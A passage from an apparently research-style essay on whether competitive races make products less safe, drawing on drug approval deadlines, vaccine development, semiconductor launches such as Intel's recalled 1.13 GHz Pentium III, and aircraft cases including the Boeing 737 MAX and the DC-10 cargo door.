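Cockburn and Henderson caution that some theories of strategic competition would also fit these results. Their data cover only the search for promising compounds, not the clinical trials that follow, and a company might search at its own pace but hurry once it knows that a rival's drug is in trials. Together, the two studies suggest that drug companies often work in parallel, with little sign that they match each other's early spending. The prize is also not winner-take-all, since a short lead adds little to a drug's later market share.

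### What a gatekeeper changes

The earlier example of a defective product shows why approval might help. The firm was competing for 100 million dollars against a rival with a success rate of 0.2 a year, and taking six months to remove a defect cost it about 14 million. Suppose an agency now inspects the product before sale, and a refusal delays the firm by a year, which costs it about 26 million. Suppose also that a defect that passed inspection would never cost the firm anything.

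The firm would leave the defect in if there were no agency, but with one it does better to fix the defect first if the agency's chance of spotting it is above 14/26, or 54 per cent. If the rival were four times as fast, the two delays would cost about 36 and 59 million, and that threshold would rise only to 61 per cent. A closer race therefore makes little difference to whether firms fix defects that the agency is almost certain to find, and neither firm has any reason to fix a defect that the agency will probably miss.

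Drug approval is demanding. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that human trials typically last five to ten years and that an application can exceed 100,000 pages. About 90 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval, and the FDA turns down roughly 40 per cent of the applications it receives. Most of these drugs presumably failed because they didn't work or did too much harm, not because anyone rushed them, but companies could have sold some of them if approval weren't required.

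### When the examiner is in a hurry

Until 1992, the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug, and companies and patients' groups complained about the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, on condition that it finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The deadlines were six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement and twelve months for the rest, and Congress cut the longer one to ten months in 1997.

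Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that approvals piled up just before the deadlines after the law. Among the more urgent drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell by a factor of twelve by the eighth month. There was no such peak in the sixth month before the law.

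*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, had already reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline had more problems after approval. The 2012 paper repeated the test on 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The table compares the odds of each event for drugs approved just before a deadline with the odds for drugs approved at other times. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals, which for the 2012 paper are calculated from its standard errors.

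| Event after approval | Odds ratio, 2008 | Odds ratio, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |

The intervals are wide because safety withdrawals are rare. If companies withdrew 2 per cent of other drugs, the 2012 estimate would imply that they withdrew about 12 per cent of drugs approved near a deadline, but anything from 3 to 39 per cent would be consistent with the data.

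Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors warned of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. A hasty review could cause harm even when approving the drug was the right decision, for instance if the label left out a dangerous interaction.

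The FDA's Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues challenged the data behind the 2008 result in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, and Carpenter's team defended its conclusion. Two later studies reached different conclusions. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and found significantly more safety problems among those approved near a deadline (Brennan 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). But FDA researchers who studied a similar number of drugs found that closeness to the deadline didn't help to predict withdrawals or black-box warnings, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Their sample contained only 11 withdrawals and 30 such warnings, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

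A drug that takes the whole review period may also be harder to judge. Cohen and his co-authors largely avoid this problem by studying deadlines unrelated to the drug. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, apparently to finish pending reviews before the new year. In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year.

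Drugs due for a decision in December didn't have more reports, which suggests that companies weren't saving their riskiest drugs for that month. The main weakness is that widely used drugs attract more reports, though adjusting for market size didn't change the result in the American data. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this rests on several assumptions and doesn't count patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

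The deadline studies measure the effects of time pressure on the regulator. They don't directly test the effects of rivalry between companies, because a drug with no competitor faced the same deadline as one in a close race. They do show a way that pressure for speed could weaken a regulator's review. Companies wanted faster decisions, Congress tied the agency's income to providing them, and the time saved may have come partly from examining drugs less thoroughly.

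### Rivalry and what companies disclose

Nobody appears to have compared the safety of drugs from close races with that of drugs that had no close rival. The most relevant studies examine competition between companies that already sell drugs or are testing them in a crowded market.

*Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) studies whether companies publish the results of their clinical trials. Publication is separate from approval. The FDA sees the trials in a company's application, but companies that keep testing a drug after approval usually don't have to send the agency the results. A 2007 law requires companies to post the results of most trials in a public registry within a year. Compliance is poor, and the FDA didn't send its first notice of violation until 2021.

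To isolate the effect of competition, Kao used the approval of important rival drugs. Companies can expect such an approval but cannot predict its date well, because the length of the FDA's priority reviews varies (226 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74). After the FDA approved a rival drug for the same disease, companies were 13 per cent less likely to report a new trial's results within two years, a drop of about 5 percentage points from 41 per cent.

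Companies became more secretive about both the drugs that later advanced and the ones they abandoned, so they weren't only hiding failures. Kao's explanation is that disclosing results can help a rival's research or sales, or weaken a later patent claim. Competition made almost no difference to the quality of the trials. Companies were 1.6 per cent less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, and their drugs were about as likely as before to reach the next stage of development.

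Secrecy can still injure patients. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart-related side effects, after 80 million patients had used it. According to Kao, Merck had learned of a higher risk of heart attacks years earlier but withheld the findings because it feared an unfavorable comparison with Pfizer's competing drug, Celebrex. Vioxx had already been approved by then, so Merck was competing for sales rather than racing to be first.

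Requiring companies to publish their results might also affect the pace of research. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that a company may slow its own project, rather than race, if it expects to learn from results that its rivals will have to disclose.

Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, came closer to measuring safety. They compared the number of competing versions of a drug with recalls caused by manufacturing faults. Their sample contained 939 recalls by 64 companies, according to Mendoza College of Business. More competition was associated with more recalls for severe faults, which leave managers little choice about whether to recall, but fewer for minor faults, where managers have more discretion. Ball and his co-authors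 suggest that competition leads companies to relax their manufacturing standards. The lower number of minor recalls could mean that companies under pressure avoid a recall when they can.

This pattern fits the view that competitors cut corners where regulators cannot easily check. The FDA compares a generic drug with the original before approving it, but it cannot watch every batch the factory makes afterward. However, the companies in this study competed mostly on price, and a company that skimps on cleaning a production line saves money more than time.

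### A prize for filing first

One part of the drug industry, generics, does have something close to a winner-take-all prize. Since 1984, US law has let a generic manufacturer rely on the original drug's trials and show only that its copy is equivalent. The first company to apply for approval this way and challenge the original's patents can win 180 days in which the FDA approves no other generic that challenges them. During that time, the company can charge far more than it can once other generics arrive.

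Manufacturers used to camp outside the FDA's offices to get their applications in first. In 2003, the agency decided that all companies that filed on the first possible day would share the exclusivity, so filing a few hours earlier no longer gave a company an advantage. But a company that files a day later still gets no share of it.

The law bases exclusivity on the filing date, which comes long before the FDA finishes checking the application, so a company has reason to file as soon as its paperwork looks complete, even if the evidence is weak. The company loses exclusivity if the FDA never approves the product. Under rules added in 2003, it also usually loses exclusivity if it hasn't won at least tentative approval within 30 months. These rules discourage weak applications but do little against false data that reviewers fail to detect.

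The case of the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy seems at first to show that such a prize can encourage fraud. In 2002, Ranbaxy was the first to file for a generic version of Lipitor, the best-selling cholesterol drug. In 2009, the FDA announced that the company had falsified data at one of its factories, in both approved and pending applications. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 to seven felonies, including making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million in fines and settlements.

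But the criminal case doesn't establish that Ranbaxy lied to file first. It concerned drugs already on the market, including an acne treatment and an epilepsy drug. Ranbaxy had told the FDA that it checked at set intervals whether some of these drugs were deteriorating in storage, but it had run some of the tests weeks or months late, and several of them on the same day. This saved work but couldn't win an exclusivity period for a drug already on sale.

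The journalist Katherine Eban, who investigated Ranbaxy for *Fortune* and in her book *Bottle of Lies*, described a 2004 internal inquiry that found invented data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. The 180-day prize exists only in the United States, so Ranbaxy evidently falsified data where it had no such race to win. A wish to save money and time, with little fear of detection, therefore explains the fraud better than the prize does, though the prize may have added to the temptation in some American applications. In a 2012 settlement with the US government, Ranbaxy had to give up any exclusivity it held on three pending drugs, which suggests that at least some of its doubtful applications were also ones where it claimed to be first.

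FDA reviewers had approved drugs based on Ranbaxy's false records. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy manager who had worked on the company's internal inquiry, alerted the agency in 2005. Reviewers who rely on an applicant's own tests need an independent way to check them, such as surprise inspections or protection for employees who report fraud.

### Competing for a COVID-19 vaccine

The pressure to be first was probably never greater than in 2020, when dozens of groups were developing COVID-19 vaccines and thousands of people were dying every day. The main American and European competitors still completed large trials before seeking approval. On September 8, the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to apply only after a Phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Phase 3 is the last stage before approval and typically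 involves thousands of volunteers.

The companies made the promise when many Americans feared that President Trump would press the FDA to authorize a vaccine before the November election. The promise had no penalties, and the companies gave up little by making it, because the FDA had already said it expected Phase 3 evidence. In October, the agency added that at least half of the volunteers should have been followed for two months after their last dose. This applied to every company, so none could get ahead in the American market by following its volunteers for less time. Pfizer announced its first results on November 9 but didn't apply until November 20, when it had enough follow-up data.

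The pledge is weak evidence that competitors can restrain themselves in a race, because the FDA had removed most of the gain from breaking it. It is hard to know what the companies would have done without the FDA. They might still have held back to protect their reputations, since a harmful vaccine given to millions of healthy people would have been a disaster for its maker.

The money also reduced the penalty for coming second. By the end of August 2020, the US government had agreed to buy or finance doses of six different vaccines. Pfizer would receive $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorized its vaccine. A company could finish a few weeks behind and still have a buyer, as long as its trial succeeded. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer's, and Moderna earned about $18 billion from it in 2021. Pfizer earned about twice as much, but it could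 also make far more doses.

The contracts protected a company from the cost of a few weeks' delay, but not from that of a year and a half. Novavax, which had one of the six agreements, didn't get American authorization until July 2022, when most people who wanted a vaccine had already had one.

The vaccines arrived quickly partly because governments paid to build production lines before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Companies also overlapped stages of testing normally run one after another, and high infection rates let the trials reach a result sooner. These time savings didn't require smaller Phase 3 trials. In most race models, by contrast, a competitor can go faster only by giving up some safety.

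Russia's health ministry, by contrast, approved the Gamaleya Institute's vaccine, Sputnik V, on August 11, 2020, after trials in 76 volunteers and before Phase 3 had begun. President Putin announced the approval as the first in the world, and the vaccine's name recalled the Soviet satellite of 1957. The government owned the institute, controlled the regulator and wanted the prestige of winning, so nobody with the power to delay the vaccine had an independent reason to do so.

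The vaccine appeared to work. In February 2021, *The Lancet* published interim Phase 3 results from about 20,000 volunteers that put its effectiveness at 91.6 per cent, although some outside scientists questioned the data. These results don't show that the early approval was sound, because officials could not have known them in August. Early approval also didn't bring lasting acceptance. Neither the World Health Organization nor the European Medicines Agency ever approved Sputnik V, and in an early 2021 poll by Russia's Levada Center, about six in ten Russians said they didn't want it.

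### The polio vaccine of 1955

A formally independent regulator may still be too weak to stop a bad product. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a large field trial. The same afternoon, after a meeting of about two hours, the US government licensed five companies to sell it. One of them, Cutter Laboratories in California, had failed to kill all the virus in some of its batches. Those batches gave children polio, and some of the children infected relatives and neighbors. About 200 people were paralyzed and 10 died.

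The field trial had tested Salk's vaccine, but it couldn't show that each new manufacturer would make the vaccine correctly. For the trial, companies had to produce consecutive batches free of live virus. This requirement was dropped for commercial sale, so a company could discard a contaminated batch and submit the next one without telling the government. In 1954, Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory responsible for vaccines, found that samples from Cutter paralyzed monkeys, but Cutter's vaccine was licensed despite her warning.

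The five companies received their licenses on the same day, and a charity had ordered millions of doses from manufacturers before the trial results came out, so a company did not have to finish first to be paid. Most of the pressure to hurry came from parents and politicians who wanted the vaccine before the summer polio season. The government suspended vaccinations in May, then tightened the safety tests and expanded the staff regulating vaccines.

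In 1958, a California jury decided that Cutter hadn't been negligent but still had to compensate two injured children, because its product was not what it had promised. This kind of liability gives a manufacturer a reason to look for faults that the official tests miss, but the verdict came three years after the children were injured.

### What approval screens out and what slips past it

Approval seems best at stopping drugs that don't work or that often cause serious harm. Only three of the 222 drugs in the study by Downing and his colleagues had to leave the market, but 32 per cent had a safety problem that came to light after approval, usually one that led the FDA to add a black-box warning or alert doctors and patients.

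A regulator can also accept weaker evidence for the sake of speed. Under its accelerated approval program, the FDA approves some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, then requires the company to run further trials to confirm them. For diseases other than cancer, this brought treatments to patients about 4.5 years sooner, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. The FDA later converted three quarters of these approvals to regular ones, but one in five of the confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements. None of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. Earlier access may be worth the weaker evidence for patients with no other treatment, and companies get the extra speed without hiding anything from the FDA.

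Even a careful review can miss very rare harms. Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in about three of every million people who received it. The company had paused its trial in October 2020 after one volunteer developed such clots, but it could not tell from a single case whether the vaccine was responsible. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in that trial, so there was a 7 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The company would have had to vaccinate more than 900,000 volunteers to expect three cases.

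## Do buyers punish a rushed product? Semiconductor races

A company can sell a new computer chip without first proving to a regulator that it is reliable. But its main customers are computer and phone makers, who test samples before building a chip into their own products and can return faulty chips or buy elsewhere. If the second view is right, this should discourage chip companies from releasing products they know to be faulty, and those that rush them out anyway should lose money.

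### Why chip makers hurry

The price of a new chip falls quickly. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, studied eight manufacturing processes for a type of memory chip that first went on sale in 1989. Their figures imply that the price fell by about $7 a month in the first year and by less than $2 a month in the second. All eight processes started more than a year after the first companies had entered the market. In its first month, each process brought in $93 to $112 less per chip than the first companies had earned in their first month.

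Starting early also costs money, because a new process ruins many chips. Factories make dozens to thousands of chips on each silicon wafer, in hundreds of operations, and a stray particle can spoil a chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Appleyard and colleagues assumed that a wafer costs $1,000 to process, or about $15 per chip if every chip works. At a yield of 50 per cent, each working chip costs $30. In seven of the eight processes, a poor yield never added more than $14 to the cost of a working chip, compared with the best process in the group. In the eighth, the yield was so low at first that a working chip cost over $1,400 more in the second month.

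Appleyard and colleagues conclude that starting late usually costs more than starting with poor yields. But they compare a delay of more than a year with differences in yield that a few more months of work might have removed. The choice is closer for a company deciding whether to wait one more month. If its yield is 50 per cent and the price is falling by $7 a month, waiting pays only if the yield rises to about 66 per cent in that month. A year later, when the price is falling more slowly, a rise to 53 per cent would be enough.

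Companies also hurry because they expect costs to fall with experience, so whoever starts first should have the lowest costs. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that this learning comes from deliberate work by engineers, not just from making more chips. A company can therefore do some of it before launch, although it loses part of the knowledge when it moves the process to the factory. Companies did better if they had a separate development plant close to the factory with the same equipment. New processes also drew engineers away from existing ones, so a process that needs a lot of repair can hold back products already on sale.

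An anonymous company studied by Appleyard and colleagues tried to change too much at once. About 90 per cent of the steps in its new process were new, compared with a more typical 50 to 55 per cent, and the work took three years instead of two. To recover some of the lost sales, managers told the development plant to start making chips for customers before the process was ready, which may have delayed it further. Another company tried to keep at least 70 per cent of its steps from one generation to the next, and made each new design on a familiar process first. In most models of races, taking more care slows a company down, but here the more cautious approach probably saved time.

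### How long to keep improving a product

Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, work out when a company should stop improving a product and launch it. Their model suits products such as computer hardware, which can be sold only until something newer makes them obsolete. Quality rises by q for each year of development, the rival's product has a fixed quality C, and the market disappears after T years. If the company has no older product to sell and launches after t years, its total sales are proportional to:

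(T − t) × qt / (qt + C)

The first part is the time left to sell the product, and the second is the company's market share. In the paper's example, q is 0.2, C is 1 and the market lasts 10 years. The best time to launch is after about 3.7 years, when the product has a quality of 0.73 and would take 42 per cent of the market. If the market lasts only 5 years, the company should launch after 2.1 years, when the product has a quality of 0.41 and would take 29 per cent. A short-lived market can therefore lower quality even if no rival is about to launch.

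A better rival product at first lengthens development, because the company needs more quality to win customers. Development time starts to shorten once the rival's product is so good that catching up no longer repays the engineers' wages. With the paper's numbers, this happens only when the rival's product is about ten times as good as the one the company would launch.

The model leaves out preemption, since the rival never responds by launching sooner. It also assumes buyers can see how good a product is, so it shows how competition can encourage better performance but not whether a company would look for faults its customers can't see.

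Some companies launch too early because they set the wrong target. Hewlett-Packard tried to halve its break-even time, the time a project takes to earn back its cost. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho prove that, in their model, a company that minimizes this time always launches earlier than is most profitable, even though the rival does nothing.

### What AMD's rivalry did to Intel

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studied the main processors in personal computers from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold 95 per cent of them. It fitted a model to prices, sales and processor performance, then used the model to estimate that without AMD, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2 per cent faster, but prices would have been 50 per cent higher and consumers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

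Processors don't wear out, so Intel also competes with the ones it has already sold. To persuade people to upgrade, it has to offer something faster, and without AMD it could charge them more for it. The result would reverse if many more buyers were purchasing their first computer. It also depends on a model of how the companies and their customers behave, since nobody could observe the industry without AMD.

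Goettler and Gordon define quality as a processor's speed on standard tests, not how often it fails. Even if a rival makes little difference to the average rate of improvement, it may still affect when a particular chip goes on sale.

### The 1.13 GHz Pentium III

After AMD released its Athlon processor in August 1999, AMD and Intel competed over clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. AMD announced a 1 gigahertz (GHz) processor, which completes a billion cycles a second, on March 6, 2000. *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair* (Diefendorff, 2000) reports that Intel followed two days later, having moved its announcement forward by several months. Diefendorff suspected that neither company would have launched so soon without the other. Customers weren't asking for that speed, since most software ran well at 0.6 GHz.

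On July 31, 2000, Intel introduced a $990, 1.13 GHz Pentium III, which it called the world's highest-performance processor for PCs (Intel, 2000). The same day, Tom Pabst reported in *Intel's Next Paper Release*, published on his hardware review site Tom's Hardware, that his sample kept crashing.

Another reviewer, Kyle Bennett, had similar trouble. But the sample sent to AnandTech, a third review site, passed all its usual tests, and its editor assumed that Pabst had received a bad chip. Bennett then tested all three samples with an Intel engineer present. None of them could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Pabst had seen processors fail that test only when someone ran them faster than their rated speed.

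Intel told Pabst on August 25 that it still had full confidence in its 1.13 GHz Pentium III, he writes in *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz* (Tom's Hardware). After more tests that weekend, Intel stopped production and recalled the chip on Monday, August 28, four weeks after the launch. AMD had begun shipping its 1.1 GHz processor a few hours earlier (Richtmyer, 2000, *Intel conducts chip recall*).

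The recall cost Intel very little. Intel said it had shipped only a very small number of the chips, while Pabst estimated 10,000 to 20,000 systems. Even 20,000 chips at full price would have been worth about $20 million. Intel's shares rose 1.3 per cent that day. The delay was more serious. Krewell (2000), in *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III*, expected the chip to return in about two months, but in December one of Intel's web pages listed it as available in the second quarter of 2001, according to SPEC's *Regarding Availability* (2000).

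Competition with AMD probably led Intel to release the chip too soon. The analyst Linley Gwennap told Computerworld that Intel had little time to get it to market, and AnandTech concluded that pressure from AMD had led Intel to release a processor that wasn't ready. These are outsiders' judgments, and nobody has shown that Intel knew about the fault. Krewell took the failure as evidence that the Pentium III design had reached its limit. Both explanations could be true, because without AMD Intel could have waited for the Pentium 4, which was due a few months later. AMD was in the same race but had demonstrated its chip at 1.1 GHz in February, so it had less need to take a risk.

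Buyers and reviewers limited the damage, but only after Dell and IBM had both agreed to sell computers with the new chip. Independent reviewers exposed the fault. Pabst also complained that Intel had left him out when it gave other sites details of the Pentium 4. A company that can withhold early information from critics has some power to discourage the testing that buyers rely on.

A fault that took longer to discover cost Intel ten times as much that year. In May 2000, Intel agreed to replace motherboards it had been shipping since November because they contained a defective memory component. The defect could make a computer restart or freeze and, in extreme conditions, corrupt data. The recall covered about a million boards and cost $200 million, according to Richtmyer. The component was not part of the race over clock speed.

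### Samsung's early move to a new transistor

Samsung took a different kind of risk in June 2022, when it became the first company to start producing 3-nanometer chips with "gate-all-around" transistors. In this design, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel on every side, which reduces leakage. Its larger rival TSMC began volume production of 3-nanometer chips six months later but kept the older design, in which the gate covers three sides. TSMC didn't adopt gate-all-around until its 2-nanometer process, which entered volume production in late 2025.

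Being first with the new transistor brought Samsung few large customers. Samsung and TSMC do not publish their yields, but press reports in 2025 put Samsung's 3-nanometer yield at about 50 per cent and TSMC's above 90. Samsung used processors made by TSMC in the three Galaxy S25 phones it launched early that year, and Google later moved production of its phone processor from Samsung to TSMC. By mid-2025, the research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the contract chip market at about 70 per cent and Samsung's at 7.

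Samsung's early move may not have caused these problems. Samsung had reportedly struggled with yields on its previous generation of chips, which used the older transistor, and Qualcomm had already begun moving its best phone processors to TSMC. The experience may help Samsung later. In July 2025, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from the company, to be made in Texas.

A low yield is also different from an unreliable product, because the factory tests its chips and discards those that fail. Samsung therefore bore most of the cost of starting early, while its customers mainly risked delays and shortages. They could protect themselves by going to TSMC.

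### What famous failures leave out

The Pentium III recall is well known because it was unusual. According to Goettler and Gordon, Intel and AMD sold processors based on 30 designs between 1993 and 2004, averaging about eight speeds each. Most of these roughly 250 versions were never recalled, though many were released while the two companies were competing closely. Launches that a company delayed to fix a fault are even less likely to become well known.

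To find out whether racing makes chips less reliable, researchers would need the failure rates of all these versions and a measure of how close the rival was at each launch. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and companies usually keep their failure rates and yields secret. The closest statistical evidence concerns speed. *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance*, a study of memory-chip plants, found that companies got new plants running sooner when their rivals had better technology, at least up to a point, though that doesn't necessarily make the chips worse.

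### Faults that buyers cannot see

Reviewers could expose the Pentium III's fault because it made computers crash. In January 2018, researchers revealed two security weaknesses, Meltdown and Spectre, in processors that had passed every ordinary test. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its memory cache, and an attacker can use them to work out passwords and other secrets. Meltdown affected most Intel processors made since 1995. Spectre also affected processors from AMD and other companies.

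Rushing to launch before a rival does not explain these weaknesses well. Intel kept the design behind Meltdown for more than 20 years, including about a decade when AMD was far behind and Intel had plenty of time to change it. AMD was under more pressure for much of that period, yet its processors were not vulnerable to Meltdown. More testing before each launch would probably not have helped, because the processors worked as designed and few people were looking for this kind of attack.

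The pursuit of faster processors explains more. *Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution* attributes the vulnerability to the industry's long focus on performance. Rivalry may have strengthened that focus, since buyers compared processors on speed but could not compare them on this kind of security. A company that gave up some speed for better protection would have looked worse in reviews. But even without a rival, Intel would have wanted faster processors so that it could sell upgrades.

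Buyers did little to punish Intel even after they learned of the weaknesses. Intel's revenue rose 13 per cent in 2018, to a record $70.8 billion. Software updates reduced the danger but slowed many computers, and replacing the affected processors would have been expensive. AMD's processors were an alternative, but they were also vulnerable to Spectre.

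## What happens when others bear the harm? Aircraft and spaceflight races

Passengers can't judge whether an aircraft is well designed, and they and the crew can die if it isn't. A government agency, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must therefore certify each new design before airlines can carry passengers in it. A crash also costs the manufacturer compensation and future sales. If the second view is right, rivalry should do little damage unless the FAA misses a fault or the manufacturer underestimates what the fault will cost.

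### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a competitor to Boeing's 737, and promised that its engines would burn up to 15 per cent less fuel. The fullest account of Boeing's response is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

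In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that the company would probably design an entirely new small aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing instead offered the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and promised to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them the MAX. One analyst put the cost of developing the MAX at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

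The MAX's larger engines sat higher and further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down, but left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led MCAS to force down the noses of a Lion Air MAX and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX until they crashed, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

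The committee found plenty of evidence of haste. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the program called an "excitement generator". In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money. A year later, managers rejected an engineer's proposal to check the measured airspeed against a computed one, partly because of the cost and partly because pilots might have needed simulator training.

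Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, it would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft with an option on 191 more, so the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The FAA eventually approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours.

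Competition with Airbus clearly explains why Boeing updated the 737 instead of replacing it, but it explains the flaw in MCAS less directly. The aircraft already had a second sensor, so lack of time alone doesn't explain why MCAS used only one. The wish to avoid training seems to have mattered more. Airlines would have liked to save on training even if Boeing had been the only supplier, but Boeing would then have had less reason to promise Southwest a refund. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and missing entries in the maintenance log. They didn't list rivalry with Airbus, but crash investigators don't usually examine commercial motives.

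The race was also far from winner-take-all. The A320neo entered service 16 months before the 737 MAX, yet Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX by the time the FAA certified it.

The crashes also hurt Boeing, costing it nearly $19 billion by January 2020. Avoiding simulator training spared the company a penalty of $200 million to $400 million, so it made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 1 or 2 percentage points. Boeing presumably thought the risk was much smaller, because it expected pilots to recognize an MCAS failure and correct it. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this kind of failure within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten and described the result as "catastrophic".

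Boeing could be cautious about a danger it recognized. In May 2017, days before the first delivery, it stopped all MAX test flights because a supplier had reported possible defects in an engine part. The prospect of a huge loss can make a company careful, but not about a risk its managers have convinced themselves is negligible.

### The DC-10's cargo door

In the early 1970s, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were selling similar three-engine wide-body aircraft, the DC-10 and the L-1011. Many people doubted that the market could support both alongside Boeing's 747. The DC-10 entered service first, in August 1971, more than eight months before the L-1011.

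The DC-10's cargo doors opened outward, so their latches had to hold against the air pressure inside. One door had already blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. On June 12, 1972, a baggage handler in Detroit had trouble closing the rear door and forced the handle down with his knee. The latches hadn't fully engaged, but the warning light in the cockpit went out. The door blew off near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilots managed to land, and nobody died.

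The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, wrote to the FAA on July 6. It asked for a door that could not appear locked unless the pins were in place, and for vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were making the changes McDonnell Douglas had recommended and that complete venting might not be feasible. Both letters are in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973).

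The FAA had drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey. McDonnell Douglas asked to issue service bulletins instead, which airlines could legally ignore, and the FAA agreed. Nearly 21 months after the Windsor accident, the rear door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off near Paris. The floor collapsed, the control cables broke and the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Four days later, the FAA made the door changes compulsory. The FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975), a later version of that order, cites a McDonnell Douglas bulletin dated a week after the Windsor accident.

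McDonnell Douglas never explained why it had opposed a directive. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* suggests that it may have wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. According to the FAA's history of the crash, the Windsor accident could have hurt sales while manufacturers were competing intensely. This motive is plausible but unproven. McDonnell Douglas had already beaten Lockheed to market, so it risked losing customers, not the race to launch first. A company worried about its reputation may be less willing to admit a fault in a product it has already sold.

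Liability can have a similar effect. Convair was the subcontractor that helped build the door. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Convair engineer Dan Applegate warned his manager in a memo that the design was dangerous (described in Design News' *Designed for Disaster*). Convair's managers didn't pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas, because they feared Convair would have to pay for the changes.

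McDonnell Douglas's records showed that the company had fitted the Turkish aircraft with a plate to stop anyone forcing the door shut, but investigators found no plate on the wreckage. The FAA therefore doubts that a directive would have prevented the crash. Still, with a directive, every airline would have known that the danger was urgent, and somebody might have checked the aircraft for the plate.

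### The Comet and the Boeing 707

The de Havilland Comet entered service as the first jet airliner in May 1952, more than six years before the Boeing 707. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. British investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because metal fatigue had caused a crack near the corner of a window.

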